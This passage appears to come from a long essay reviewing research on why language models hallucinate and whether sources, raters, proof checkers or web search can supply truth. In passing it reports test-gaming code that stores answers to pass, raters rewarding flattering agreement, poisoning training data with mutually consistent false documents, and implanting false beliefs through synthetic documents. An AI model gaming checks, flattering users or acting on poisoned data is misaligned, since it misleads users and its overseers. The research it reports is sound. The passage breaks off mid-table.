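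The proof also does not show how often a model errs. A model could err on infinitely many questions that make up a negligible share of what people ask. For example, there are infinitely many questions more than a million words long, and nobody asks them. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument, and its subtitle adds that "innate" inevitability cannot explain the problems people have with models in practice. The argument does not apply to the singleton theorem, which gives an error rate, and errors on a fifth of birthdays are not negligible.

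Kalai and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues among those who consider hallucination inevitable, and respond with the example of their database, which returns "I don't know" for any question whose answer it does not contain. Much of this disagreement comes from different definitions of hallucination. If a hallucination is any mismatch with the correct output, "I don't know" is a hallucination whenever a correct answer exists, though most users would not call it one. In the ordinary sense, a model that cannot know everything can still avoid hallucinating by abstaining.

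*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) combines the two approaches. It argues that computational limits and imperfect data set a minimum rate of hallucination, and that grading then raises the rate. For everyday questions, the computational limits shown by the diagonal proof account for little of that minimum, but missing data could account for much of it.

### Where this leaves the two problems

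An error about a birthday that is missing from the training text does not fit either of Mácha's problems well, because it comes from a lack of data. Nobody reported the date falsely, and a date is no harder to represent than any other fact. Reliably marking every true sentence would not help, since the theorem already assumes that every training sentence is true. Even a learner with thousands of birthday claims correctly labelled true or false could not work out the birthday of someone none of them mentioned.

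*Language Without Propositions* implies two incompatible classifications of the error when a model invents a birthday that appears nowhere in its training text. Mácha lists incomplete data among the flaws that the truth source problem covers, which would make the error a source problem. But the invented birthday is also a confabulation, and he blames confabulation on representation alone. It would be clearer to treat missing evidence as a separate cause, because its remedies are also different: more data, a web search or an admission of ignorance.

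Better representation would not supply the missing date either. Suppose a model had a separate unit for each of the 365 possible claims about someone's birthday, as Mácha's design would allow. With no evidence, the most accurate value for every unit would be 1/365. The model would represent every proposition properly but still lack the answer. It might detect its uncertainty more easily, but that would help only if its output expressed the uncertainty.

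The theorem is not specifically about truth. *Innovation* (2026) observes that in Kalai and Vempala's original framework, a "fact" is any statement that has some chance of appearing in the documents. A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates, in this sense, exactly when it writes something that is not in Wikipedia. The later proof divides plausible texts into valid texts and errors, but it works for any such division in which the training text contains no errors. Under the same conditions, a model trained on the encyclopedia of an invented world would make up birthdays for that world's minor characters at the same rate.

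The account includes representation as a second source of error. If a model would be a poor judge even with the best possible weights, the inequality again forces it to write errors, however much data it has. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with an old kind of model that predicts each word from the previous two. For both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", its input is only "out of", so it cannot distinguish when "her mind" or "his mind" should follow and must be wrong at least half the time. In a more recent example, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when they asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens, which hide its spelling. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and found the single D.

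Invented references are a more serious case, and Kalai and colleagues concede that their singleton argument does not explain them well. Books and articles tend to appear many times, in other works' references, on their authors' web pages and in library catalogues. The singleton rate should therefore be low, but invented references have been one of the most prominent kinds of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that poor representation could be to blame, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. This is close to Mácha's diagnosis, although a network that stores titles unreliably could still contain propositions.

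The argument about incentives has less to do with either problem. Mácha counts the overconfidence that post-training can produce as another expression of the representation problem. But when Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that only correct answers would earn credit and that it should guess if unsure, its rate of wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. The model's weights, and whatever facts they represent, were the same both times. Most of the extra errors came from the change in instructions, and storing facts better would have prevented them only if it also supplied the missing answers.

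## Whether training can extract truth from text that mixes truth and falsehood

Kalai and colleagues assume an error-free training text, which no developer has. Real training text contradicts itself on many subjects, and nothing in it reliably marks which claims are true. Models still get most well-known facts right, so training must sometimes recover the truth without labels. The simplest explanation is that the true answer tends to appear more often than any single false one. People who know Australia's capital all write "Canberra", but people who get it wrong may name different cities.

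### Majority votes and shared errors

Suppose 101 documents answer a question that has two possible answers, and each document independently has a 60% chance of being right. On average about 61 of them are right, with a standard deviation of √(101 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 5. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer are right, which is at least two standard deviations below the average. So the majority is right about 98% of the time, compared with 60% for a single document.

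If all the documents copy one source, they are right or wrong together, and the majority is still right 60% of the time. Partial copying is nearly as bad. If the 101 documents come from five independent sources, with about twenty copies of each, the majority is right whenever at least three of the sources are, which happens 68% of the time.

Voting can also do harm. If there are only two possible answers and each document is right with a probability of 0.4, the majority is right about 2% of the time. But suppose there are more possible answers, with 40% of the documents right and the other 60% spread evenly over ten wrong answers. Each wrong answer then gets 6%, and the right one is by far the most common. If that 60% all gave the same wrong answer, it would easily be the most common. The result therefore depends mostly on whether the wrong documents make the same error.

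After pretraining alone, a model that has learned its text perfectly gives each answer as often as the writers did, rather than always choosing the answer that wins this vote. In the first example, it would be right about 60% of the time. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a model cannot beat the best of the writers it learned from if each of them is equally likely to have answered any given question.

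The vote happens when the model writes its answer, and lowering the temperature strengthens the majority. It raises each probability to the power of 1/temperature and rescales the results. If the right answer has a 60% probability and the wrong one 40%, the odds are 1.5 to 1. At a temperature of 0.2 they become 1.5⁵ to 1, or about 7.6 to 1, so the model is right 88% of the time. At a temperature of zero it always gives the most common answer. When errors are independent, randomness should therefore make factual answers less accurate, though Mácha thinks a little of it usually improves them.

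Voting can even combine the knowledge of specialists. For example, ten writers might each know a different subject perfectly and guess at random among ten answers on the other nine. On any question, one writer knows the right answer and the other nine each guess it a tenth of the time, so the right answer makes up 19% of all the answers and each wrong answer makes up 9%. A model that picked the most common answer would be right on all ten subjects, though each writer is right only 19% of the time overall.

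Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained models with 50 million parameters on games from the website Lichess between players rated no higher than a set limit. The training data included each game's moves and result, but not the players' ratings or the rules. At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a level of about 1500. Most of the gain came from a small share of positions, presumably those where one weak player blunders but most others would not. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not play better than those players, which Zhang and colleagues link to a lack of variety in its data.

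All of this depends on the experts' errors being uncorrelated, a condition that *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) places on the result. Chess blunders probably come closer to meeting it than factual errors do, because a weak player's blunder depends on what that player happened to overlook. People who falsely remember a seahorse emoji all make the same mistake, so their documents are about as useful as copies of a single document, even if they never read each other's posts.

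### When right and wrong answers are equally common

Training a model on equal amounts of truth and falsehood is a good way to test whether training favours the truth for any reason other than its frequency. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, including arithmetic, equations and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random. In another they were coherent errors, meaning falsehoods that follow one consistent rule or story, and a single false rule produced all the wrong solutions to problems of the same type.

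Checking whether a model gives the correct solution a higher probability than a wrong one is a biased test of whether it has learned to favour correct solutions. Suppose half the solutions in the training text are correct, an error can take any of twelve forms, and the model only matches the frequencies in that text. It gives the correct solution a probability of 50%. If it has not memorised which error went with which problem, it spreads the other 50% over the twelve forms, at about 4% each. The correct solution is then more probable than any single error, even though the model gives correct solutions and errors the same total probability.

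Krestnikov avoids this by adding up the probabilities of every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + total P of all possible wrong solutions)

A model that only matches frequencies scores exactly 50% on this measure, however many forms the error can take.

The models with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution a share of 59.0% against random errors, and 59.4% on a second collection of problems that was built differently. This preference is real but modest. The biased test made it look much larger, because the correct solution won 87.4% of the comparisons there. Smaller models showed no preference on the first collection, but on the second it appeared from 12 million parameters upwards. Their low scores are hard to interpret, because very small models assign a good deal of probability to wrong solutions that never occurred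 in their training text.

Against the main coherent errors, there was no preference for the correct solution at any size. Its share ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%. This share was below 50% because the false solutions were slightly shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. Among solutions of equal length, it ranged from 46.7% to 49.3%.

A later experiment, on models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, changed the method for generating errors in the training text. In one condition, the wrong answer to a multiplication problem was the right answer plus one of ten fixed amounts. The last digit of a number in the problem determined which amount, so a model could learn to predict the error. The table gives the correct answer's share on problems the models had not seen in training.

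| How the training text chose its wrong answers | Share of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By a fixed rule too complex for the models to learn | 53.2–56.1% |
| By one false rule for all problems | 49.3–50.7% |
| By a rule that depends on one visible digit | 43.1–44.7% |
| No wrong answers in the text | 96.4–99.0% |

The errors in the second row followed a rule, but the models could not learn it and treated them much like random errors. The effect of an error seems to depend on whether a model can predict it from the problem.

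The fourth row does not show that the models preferred the false rule. In the models with 474 million parameters, the correct answer still had a share of 65.1% when compared only with the wrong answer that the rule selects. Its share fell below 50% only when Krestnikov also counted all other possible errors. The models may have been less sure of their arithmetic, and the saved results cannot rule that out.

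Training did favor the correct solution over one coherent error, which corrupted only the first multiplication and left the remaining steps correct. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution had a share of 55.6%. Krestnikov has no explanation for this, so it remains unclear which features of a false rule let it survive training.

The paper's latest version no longer claims to have established the explanation its title refers to, which is that training compresses text and a system of correct answers is easier to compress than a list of unrelated mistakes. In an early experiment that seemed to support this explanation, models ranked the correct solution first in 47% of comparisons when the errors came from one false rule and 79% when they came from two. But the correct solution's share of the probability was 47.9% with one rule and 47.8% with two, so the apparent gain came from splitting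 the same probability between two false answers. The latest version also withdraws the claims that coherent errors push the preference for truth below chance and that this preference exists at every model size.

Models come to prefer a coherent error when it is only somewhat more common than the truth, while random errors have trouble winning even as a large majority. When coherent errors made up 60% of the solutions, models preferred the false answer in 72% of comparisons, and at 80% they preferred it in 90%. The comparison is fair here because a coherent error takes only one form. With four random errors for every correct solution, a model that matched frequencies would give the correct one a share of 20%, but the models gave it 36.1%.

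These models are far smaller than commercial ones, and school mathematics differs from general knowledge. Krestnikov also tested the coherent condition on Wikipedia paragraphs, replacing every "France" with "Japan", every "Paris" with "Tokyo" and so on. Models trained on an equal mix of original and altered paragraphs again showed no preference for the originals. But a false Wikipedia in which every name changes consistently is an extreme case. Most real falsehoods conflict with something else in the training text, as the claim that a seahorse emoji exists conflicts with the official emoji lists, and a larger model might be able to use such conflicts to identify falsehoods. People who poison training data can exploit the same weakness by making their false documents agree with one another.

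### Learning which sources to trust

A vote works better if reliable sources count for more. Suppose Sydney and Canberra are the only candidates for Australia's capital. Five independent documents say Sydney, each from a source that is right 60% of the time, and one says Canberra, from a source that is right 90% of the time. Each of the five multiplies the odds on Sydney by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, for a combined factor of about 7.6. The single document multiplies the odds on Canberra by 0.9/0.1, or 9. If both cities were equally likely at the start, Canberra now has a probability of 54%, even though five of the six documents say Sydney.

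Without labels, a model would have to learn how reliable each source is from the text itself, for example from how well the source's claims fit with other documents. Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) gave some of the first evidence that this can happen in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases and trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters in two stages.

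In the first stage, the model saw questions and answers about the aliases, along with definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra". Each definition began with one of two random strings that named its source. One source's definitions always agreed with the questions and answers, and the other's never did. In the second stage, the model saw only new definitions from both sources, with nothing to indicate which were right. It still learned more from the source that had been reliable before, answering questions about that source's aliases more accurately.

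The effect was small, and it was noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters. In most tests, it also disappeared when the real name did not come last in the definition. In one test, which asked directly who an alias referred to, the model did better with a source it had never seen than with the reliable one, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain. The model may have mainly learned to discount the unreliable source rather than to favour the reliable one.

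Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, found a much stronger effect in a simpler task. They trained GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots from two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which contradicted each other about every chatbot. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included descriptions with no named source, which agreed with one outlet or the other. The researchers then asked the model about the other 20. It gave the TechNews version 98% of the time when the unattributed descriptions had always agreed with TechNews, 100% when they had agreed with it 90% of the time, 92% when they had agreed with it 75% of the time, and 60% when they had agreed with both outlets equally often.

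The third result is encouraging because the model came close to always following TechNews, the better outlet, which gives more right answers than following it 75% of the time to match its record. However, the task required only recalling a description. When Berglund and colleagues also required the model to act as the chatbot the reliable source had described, their early results were inconclusive.

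Real web pages rarely begin with a code that sums up their reliability, so a model would have to use cues such as style. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and wrote contradictory biographies of them in different styles. After training on both versions, Llama 2 gave the newspaper version a higher probability than the novel version in 63.9% of tests, and than the social media version in 60.7%. It favored the correctly spelled version over the poorly spelled one in 59.5%. In a separate series of models, the preference for newspapers grew with model size.

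Li and colleagues think these preferences come from agreement with the majority. To test this, they attributed conflicting biographies to invented newspapers and added unattributed biographies that mostly supported one group of newspapers. The model then tended to favor that group's claims about other people too, where it had no supporting evidence. The researchers could also change the model's preferences from pretraining. When the other biographies supported novels and newspapers equally, the preference for newspapers disappeared, and when nine in ten supported the novels, it reversed.

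So a model can learn which sources to trust without labels, but it judges them by how well they agree with other text. This helps when a source that usually agrees with the majority contradicts it on one point, as a neurology textbook does on the myth that people use only ten percent of their brains. It doesn't help when most sources share an error on a whole subject, because the sources that repeat the error will look the most reliable.

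In a test at Google, larger models agreed more with professional fact-checkers. Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues (2023), in *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models*, collected disputed claims that certified fact-checking organisations had reviewed, such as the claim that writing on banknotes makes them invalid. They asked three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 whether each claim was true. False claims outnumbered true ones by more than seven to one, so they averaged each model's accuracy on true claims and its accuracy on false ones. This average was 51% for the smallest model, which is close to guessing, 72% for the middle one and 80% for the largest.

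The rising scores don't show that models learned whom to trust, although we would expect the same pattern if they had. The smallest model rejected nearly everything, including 95% of the true claims. The larger models improved by accepting more true claims, but the middle and largest models both rejected 77% of the false ones. A larger model also remembers more, so it might get a claim right because it has learned the relevant facts, or the fact-check itself, without giving trusted publishers any special weight.

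### Personas and common myths

People who believe a popular myth all make roughly the same claim, so myths are coherent errors that arose outside the laboratory. In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA to test how models deal with them. *TriEval* (2026), which uses part of the test, describes TruthfulQA's 817 questions as designed to make models state falsehoods with confidence. Lin and her colleagues found that models repeated human misconceptions and that larger models were generally less truthful. A larger model is better at predicting text, including the myths in it. But a 2022 follow-up found that truthfulness rose again beyond a certain size.

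A model that repeats myths may still have learned which claims are myths. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) suggests that this is possible because truthful writers tend to resemble one another, for instance in their formal style and in the facts they agree on, and falsehoods also tend to cluster in the same documents. A model trained to predict this text could therefore learn a "truthful persona", a representation of the kind of writer who is usually right. Depending on the context, it could then answer as that kind of writer or as a less reliable one.

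To test whether learning true answers to some questions makes a model more truthful on unrelated ones, researchers trained Alpaca, an early open chatbot model, on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions. On the other 20%, an automatic judge rated 39% of its answers as truthful before training and 74% after. Human judges gave lower figures, 32% and 58%, but also found a large improvement. The questions were factually unrelated, so learning that blood type does not affect personality could not teach the model that one day's weather is weak evidence about the climate. Training on false answers reduced the automatic score to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia questions did not improve it, which suggests that the gain did not come from practice at answering questions.

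Many TruthfulQA questions assume something false, so a model can improve by learning to say "no". Joshi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which could explain part of the result. On a second set of misconceptions, the share of truthful answers rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. The model may have learned to reject the premise of a certain type of question, either in addition to or instead of using a general representation of a truthful writer.

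TruthfulQA scores now reveal little about pretraining, partly because a small amount of post-training can change them greatly. In the experiment, Alpaca improved as much when trained on a fifth of the questions as on four fifths. The questions and answers are also public, so a current model's training text may include them. A model that rejects every myth in the test may do so because it was trained to reject them, not because pretraining separated the myths from the facts.

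Joshi and colleagues trained tiny models on artificial equations to see where a truthful persona could come from. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one. For example, an operator applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 under its true meaning, addition, or 1 under its false meaning, subtraction. In one version of the text, some of the invented writers almost always used the true meanings and others almost never did. In the other version, each writer was truthful about some operators and not about others, with little overlap between writers.

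The researchers then tested the models on writers whose equations in the training text covered three operators but not a fourth. When the text contained a group of generally truthful writers, the models predicted that a writer who had been right about the first three operators would be right about the fourth. Without such a group, the predictions showed no clear pattern, and the models even predicted that the most truthful of the new writers would be wrong about the fourth operator, because the most similar writer in the training text had been wrong about it. The training text contained the true answers in both cases, but the models could generalise truthfulness only when the same writers tended to be right about different things.

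In the first version, probes could read both the true and the false answer from a model's hidden states before it answered, whichever writer it was imitating. So the model seems to have computed both answers and then output the one that matched the writer. If large models do the same, pretraining can teach a model what is true without making it more likely to state it, and post-training only needs to change which answer the model outputs. However, the experiment made this unusually easy because every equation began with a label for its writer. In real text, a model has to infer who is writing, and a writer who is reliable on one subject may not be reliable on others.

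### Warnings that training passes over

*Negation Neglect* (Mayne et al., 2026) found that including warnings in training documents that their claims are false hardly reduces a model's belief in those claims. This is surprising if models can learn from indirect cues which sources are reliable, because an explicit warning should help even more. After further training on documents that presented fabricated claims and also called them false, a model's rate of belief in the claims rose from 2.5% to 88.6%. Without the warnings, it rose to 92.4%.

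The model could interpret the warnings correctly, since it identified the claims as false when the same documents were in its prompt. The failure occurred only when it was trained on them.

A likely reason is that training makes every sentence of a document more probable, including the false ones. If a document says "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and adds in the next paragraph that this is untrue, the model learns to predict both statements. But a user who later asks about Australia's capital does not supply the warning, and the false sentence fits the question better than the warning does. When the document is in the prompt, the warning is part of the input the model uses to answer.

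If this explanation is right, the effect should be smaller when the denial is part of the claim itself, as in "Sydney is not the capital of Australia." That sentence is true, so learning to predict it doesn't teach a model anything false.

The effect also shrinks when the claim is absurd. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on generated documents that supported false claims, and tried marking the documents as false. The mark weakened the models' belief in egregious claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. It did not weaken their belief in less obvious falsehoods, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air, even though the models could identify the mark when asked. A model's earlier training text repeatedly contradicts the gravity claim, which supports the mark, but contains little that contradicts the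 concrete claim. Slocum and colleagues also found that the apparent credibility of the people and institutions named in the documents made little difference.

These results seem to conflict with the source reliability experiments by Krasheninnikov and colleagues and by Berglund and colleagues, but the training data differed. In those experiments, other documents repeatedly agreed with one source and contradicted the other, so telling the sources apart helped the model predict its training text. A warning that no other document supports does not help the model in this way, however clearly it is worded.

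This creates a difficulty for Mácha, who describes the truth source problem as arising because nothing marks the false sentences. A developer could in principle mark every false sentence, but the model might still learn most of the falsehoods if the marks were only more text in the same documents. Removing the false sentences or rewriting them as denials should work better, but the developer would first have to know which sentences are false. Labels have more influence in a prompt, but even there, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found in *Whose Facts Win?* that repeating a claim from a less credible source can reverse a model's preference for the more credible source.

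## Whether something other than text can supply truth

Besides training a model on text, developers can pay people to rate or correct its answers, reward answers that pass a program's check, or let the model search the web before it replies. In *Language Without Propositions*, Mácha grants that human correction may remove the most blatant falsehoods, but he regards users and search results as unreliable and argues that a model joined to a search engine still cannot represent a proposition. He leaves out programs that check answers, which are the best evidence against his view.

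### People who rate answers

Ratings reward whatever convinces the raters, and accuracy is only part of that. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) measures how much accuracy matters, using 115,396 votes from Arena, a website where people type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and can pick the one they prefer. A language model scored each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10, and the researchers estimated how much accuracy, length and other features influenced the votes.

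Accuracy had the largest influence, but mainly by ruling out very bad answers. Other things being equal, a typical user preferred an answer scoring 7 to one scoring 3 73% of the time, but a perfect answer to one scoring 7 only 57% of the time. An answer one standard deviation longer than the other won 60% of the time. These effects add up on a log-odds scale, where the lower score subtracts 0.29 and the extra length adds 0.39. So an answer scoring 7 should beat a perfect answer that is one standard deviation shorter about 52% of the time.

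A language model assigned the accuracy scores, and a second model placed only an estimated 81% of answers in the same broad band (low, middle or high). Some votes may therefore seem unrelated to accuracy only because the scores are wrong.

A model trained on many votes for longer, less accurate answers learns to give the kind of answers that win votes. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on human preferences raised the evaluators' ratings by 9.4 points while correctness fell by 1.8. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) lists earlier findings that could explain such a gap, namely that people overestimate how factual assertive answers are and prefer answers that agree with them. For example, a user who believes that Sydney is Australia's capital may well reward a model for confirming it.

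Raters often fail to check an answer even when its sources are one click away. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied votes on answers that cited web pages. In a sample of about 800 conversations, citations that supported the claim were associated with more votes (a coefficient of 0.285), but so were irrelevant citations (0.273). Other raters were more careful. In *SciArena* (2025), which covers questions about scientific literature, users clearly preferred citations that supported the text. The human judges in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) penalised answers whose citations did not match the reference list, a mistake readers can spot without opening any source.

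Another way to improve ratings is to delay them. *RLHS* (2025) proposes that people rate an answer after seeing a simulation of its consequences, and reports that models trained this way served users' real interests better than models trained on immediate ratings. This should work for advice about which product to buy, but it would do little for questions about the birthday of someone long dead, because a wrong date rarely has consequences that the user would notice.

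Correcting a model's answers one by one has a different drawback, because training it on new facts may make it hallucinate about facts it already knew. Mácha cites an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues in which a model did this more as the share of new facts in its fine-tuning examples grew.

### Programs and proof checkers

A program can check answers without relying on what anyone finds convincing. In the simplest case, a model writes code, and a second program runs it on inputs whose correct outputs are known. Training then raises the probability of answers that pass. But the check covers only the tested inputs. If the tests for a sorting program use three lists, a program that merely stores the sorted versions of those lists will pass.

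Proof checkers avoid this limit because a proof covers every case. Most of this work uses the checker Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs in full detail. Lean's core is a small program, the kernel, which checks whether each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and the steps already proved, so the result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how reliable the writer is.

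A model can therefore propose a proof, see where it fails and try again. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas et al., 2026) reports that an agent using Lean solved 9 of 353 open problems from the collection named after the mathematician Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars each. The failed attempts on the other 344 problems produced no false theorems, because a proof that Lean rejects leaves the question open. Kalai and colleagues want chatbots to abstain when they are unsure, and a proof checker in effect makes a system do so.

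*Stafford's conjecture on cyclicity of torsion modules* (2026) describes a proof that changed when it was checked in Lean. The conjecture concerns whether certain algebraic structures can each be generated from a single element. AI agents wrote a complete argument in the style of an ordinary paper, and other agents reviewed it. When agents then translated it into Lean, they had to change parts of the argument because Lean could not verify some of the original steps as written. The published text follows the Lean proof, with each statement matched to a statement in the code.

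This counts against the second step of Mácha's argument, that a system must represent truth internally to avoid falsehood. A system that publishes only what Lean accepts will avoid false proofs whatever its hidden states contain. Mácha could reply that the propositions are now in the Lean code, where each has a definite place and someone can change it separately. That is true, so a system can meet his conditions even if its language model does not.

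Lean verifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. The formal statement should say that for every number n there is such a pair above n. If the author leaves out "above n", the statement becomes trivial, since 3 and 5 are such a pair whatever n is. Lean would accept the proof, and a reader who didn't check the formal statement might believe that a famous problem had been solved.

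Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement with the intended one. The Stafford paper reviewed the match between its printed statements and the Lean ones. In *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), where AI agents found the proofs, the human author checked the main Lean definitions and statements. Its formal proofs also assume some published results that nobody translated into Lean, so anyone who accepts the conclusions that depend on those results has to trust the earlier papers.

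Readers must still take much less on trust than usual. *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026) builds on a manuscript that an internal OpenAI model produced. The paper's author had no part in producing the manuscript and chose to rely on a formal proof instead of the manuscript's text. A second, independently written checker confirmed the main theorems, in case the first had a fault.

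Most facts about history or people cannot be checked this way. A proof contains everything needed to decide whether it is valid, but a person's birth is over, and its date can be checked only against what witnesses said and clerks wrote down. Developers can reward a model when a program finds that its answer matches a database of birthdays, but the program still relies on what people entered in the database.

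Some records are exceptions because they create the facts they list. An emoji is standard because it is in the official emoji standard, so a program that searched the list could settle whether there is a standard seahorse emoji as firmly as Lean settles whether a proof is valid. Instruments such as thermometers also provide evidence that is not testimony, although someone has to make them properly and record the place and time of each reading.

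### Documents and hints in the prompt

For everything else, a model can search for documents and base its answer on them. This supplies evidence that the training text lacked, but the model then has to determine which documents are reliable.

In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) examined how well models do this. They invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, so that no model could already know the answers, and used GPT-4o to write documents about them in styles ranging from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction. They gave each document a web address identifying its supposed source and instructed the models to ignore untrustworthy sources.

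In the first task, the only document with the answer was unreliable, and the model should have replied that it did not know. OpenAI's o3 answered anyway in more than 99% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but it answered 37% of the time when the source was the anonymous forum 4chan and 71% when it was fan fiction. The models did far better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one. In 11 of 12 source pairings, o3 missed the right answer at most 8% of the time. But when o3 had to summarise both documents, it included the unreliable document's claim in 41% to 56% of summaries, excluding pairings with the forum Reddit, where it did worse.

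When asked directly, the models could tell which sources were better. They had what they needed to distrust the fan fiction and were told to do so, but they often used it anyway when no other source offered an answer. So marking unreliable sources in a prompt is not enough either, because the model must also act on the mark. The models tested are several generations behind the current ones, and the reasoning models among them already did better than the others on most of the test.

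Some of the failures were also cautious. In a version with real news articles, Gemini failed to give the Reuters answer in 24% of cases, but it replied "I don't know" in 22%, so it rarely repeated the unreliable article.

Hints make it possible to calculate how much trust a source deserves. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, gave small Qwen and Gemma models questions with four options, a hint that named one of them, and a statement of how often the source of the hint was right. If the source is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, the hint should change the log-odds of the named option by

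log(3r / (1 − r))

At a stated accuracy of 25%, which is chance, this is log 1, or zero, so the hint should have no effect. Below 25%, the model should move away from the named option. But both models moved towards it at 25%, and even at 0%. Between stated accuracies of 5% and 95%, the effect of the hint should have grown by 5.89, but it grew by 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma.

The models moved away from an option when a professor said it was *not* the answer, so they were not simply drawn to any option the prompt mentioned. But they moved towards options suggested by "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", by 0.44 on average, enough to raise an option from 50% to 61%. A suggestion from the user's dog had an average effect of at least 2, enough to raise an option from 50% to 88%.

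Guo and colleagues tested only models with about two to four billion parameters, and larger ones may weigh hints better. They also trained a toy model to see how the habit could arise. It received the same reward for following an informative source as for following a worthless one, and it learned to follow both. If human raters reward agreement, their ratings could similarly make a model worse at judging what it reads, though this experiment does not show that this happened in the real models.

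These results support Mácha's distrust of user input. But the user is the best source a model could have on some subjects, such as their own birthday or what is in their fridge, and a model that ignored users would lose that knowledge.

Web searches often return documents that disagree. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) measures how a model handles this by splitting its answer into single claims and comparing each one with every document. Three models wrote short reports on 100 subjects from conflicting documents. Between 51% and 54% of the claims in these reports agreed with some documents and contradicted others. Detailed instructions to hedge and to name sources barely changed this share, which rose to 56% for Qwen3-32B. However, the measure may be unfair to careful reports, because "one source reports X and another reports Y" can count as two one-sided claims.

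Gemini-3.1-flash-lite improved more when told where web pages conflicted with its answer than when told to consider the evidence carefully. On TruthfulQA questions with two possible answers, it scored 84.9% with ten web pages to read, 86.8% with the instructions to consider the evidence carefully, and 89.0% when it could revise its answer after learning of the conflicts. Where there was a conflict, it corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed only 5 of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. These gains required no change to the model's internals, and they are further evidence against Mácha's claim that hybrid systems are ineffective.

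In one of the spoiled answers, a model had correctly said that chewing gum is legal in Singapore and that only importing and selling it are illegal. It changed its answer because several pages that looked authoritative said that chewing it was illegal too. The method treats all documents as equal, so an error that many of them share can outweigh the correct information, as it can in training. When the researchers had a model rate the documents' trustworthiness first, the score rose only from 85.0% to 85.2%.

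### Depending on testimony, as people do

People have the same difficulty. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) points out that no one verifies firsthand that germs cause fevers, so what people believe depends on whom they decide to trust. Even preschool children prefer informants who have been right before.

Guan tested whether models do this too, using an invented village where two people forecast the level of the river. One had been right in 18 of the past 20 weeks and the other in 10. All six models had more confidence in the better forecaster's new forecasts, by between 16 and 41 points on a scale of 100. Five of them also gave more credit to that person's explanations of other natural events, such as a summer fever, but hardly any more to explanations that involved spirits. So models can use a track record when they are given one, and they limit which other claims they apply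 it to. Guo and colleagues' models were given only a stated percentage and were mostly much smaller, and it is not clear which difference matters more.

Human trust isn't a high standard either. In an earlier study that Guan describes, people in 24 countries found obscure, empty statements more credible when they came from a scientist than from a spiritual guru. Even mathematicians have had to take a lot on trust. More than a hundred contributed to the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to about 15,000 pages. In October 2026, AI agents at the company Axiom Math finished translating the proof into Lean and found a gap nearly 40 years old, according to 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026).

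Shanahan stresses that people can sometimes look for themselves instead of relying on testimony, but they can't do this for most historical facts. A historian who finds a birth certificate still has to trust the clerk who filled it in. A model that can search archives is in a similar position, except that it seems more likely to repeat a bad source when it has no better one.

The truth source problem therefore has a good solution in mathematics, once someone has confirmed that the formal statement is the right one, and in programming, for whatever the tests cover. It also has a good solution for facts that an official record creates, if the model consults the record. For most other facts about the world, such as birthdays and battles, models still depend on testimony, and better sources will help only if models give more weight to the reliable ones.

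## Whether hidden states separate true from false

When no proof checker or official record can settle a claim, a model has to rely on what it has learned. Mácha's first condition for representing a proposition is a definite truth value. Researchers test for one by looking for a truth direction, a direction in the space of hidden states along which true and false statements separate.

### Finding a truth direction

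Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but the simplest method works the same way with two. Suppose a model has these hidden states after reading four statements:

| Statement | Hidden state | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (5, 2) | 12 |
| Tokyo is in Japan | (3, 4) | 10 |
| Paris is in Japan | (1, 3) | 5 |
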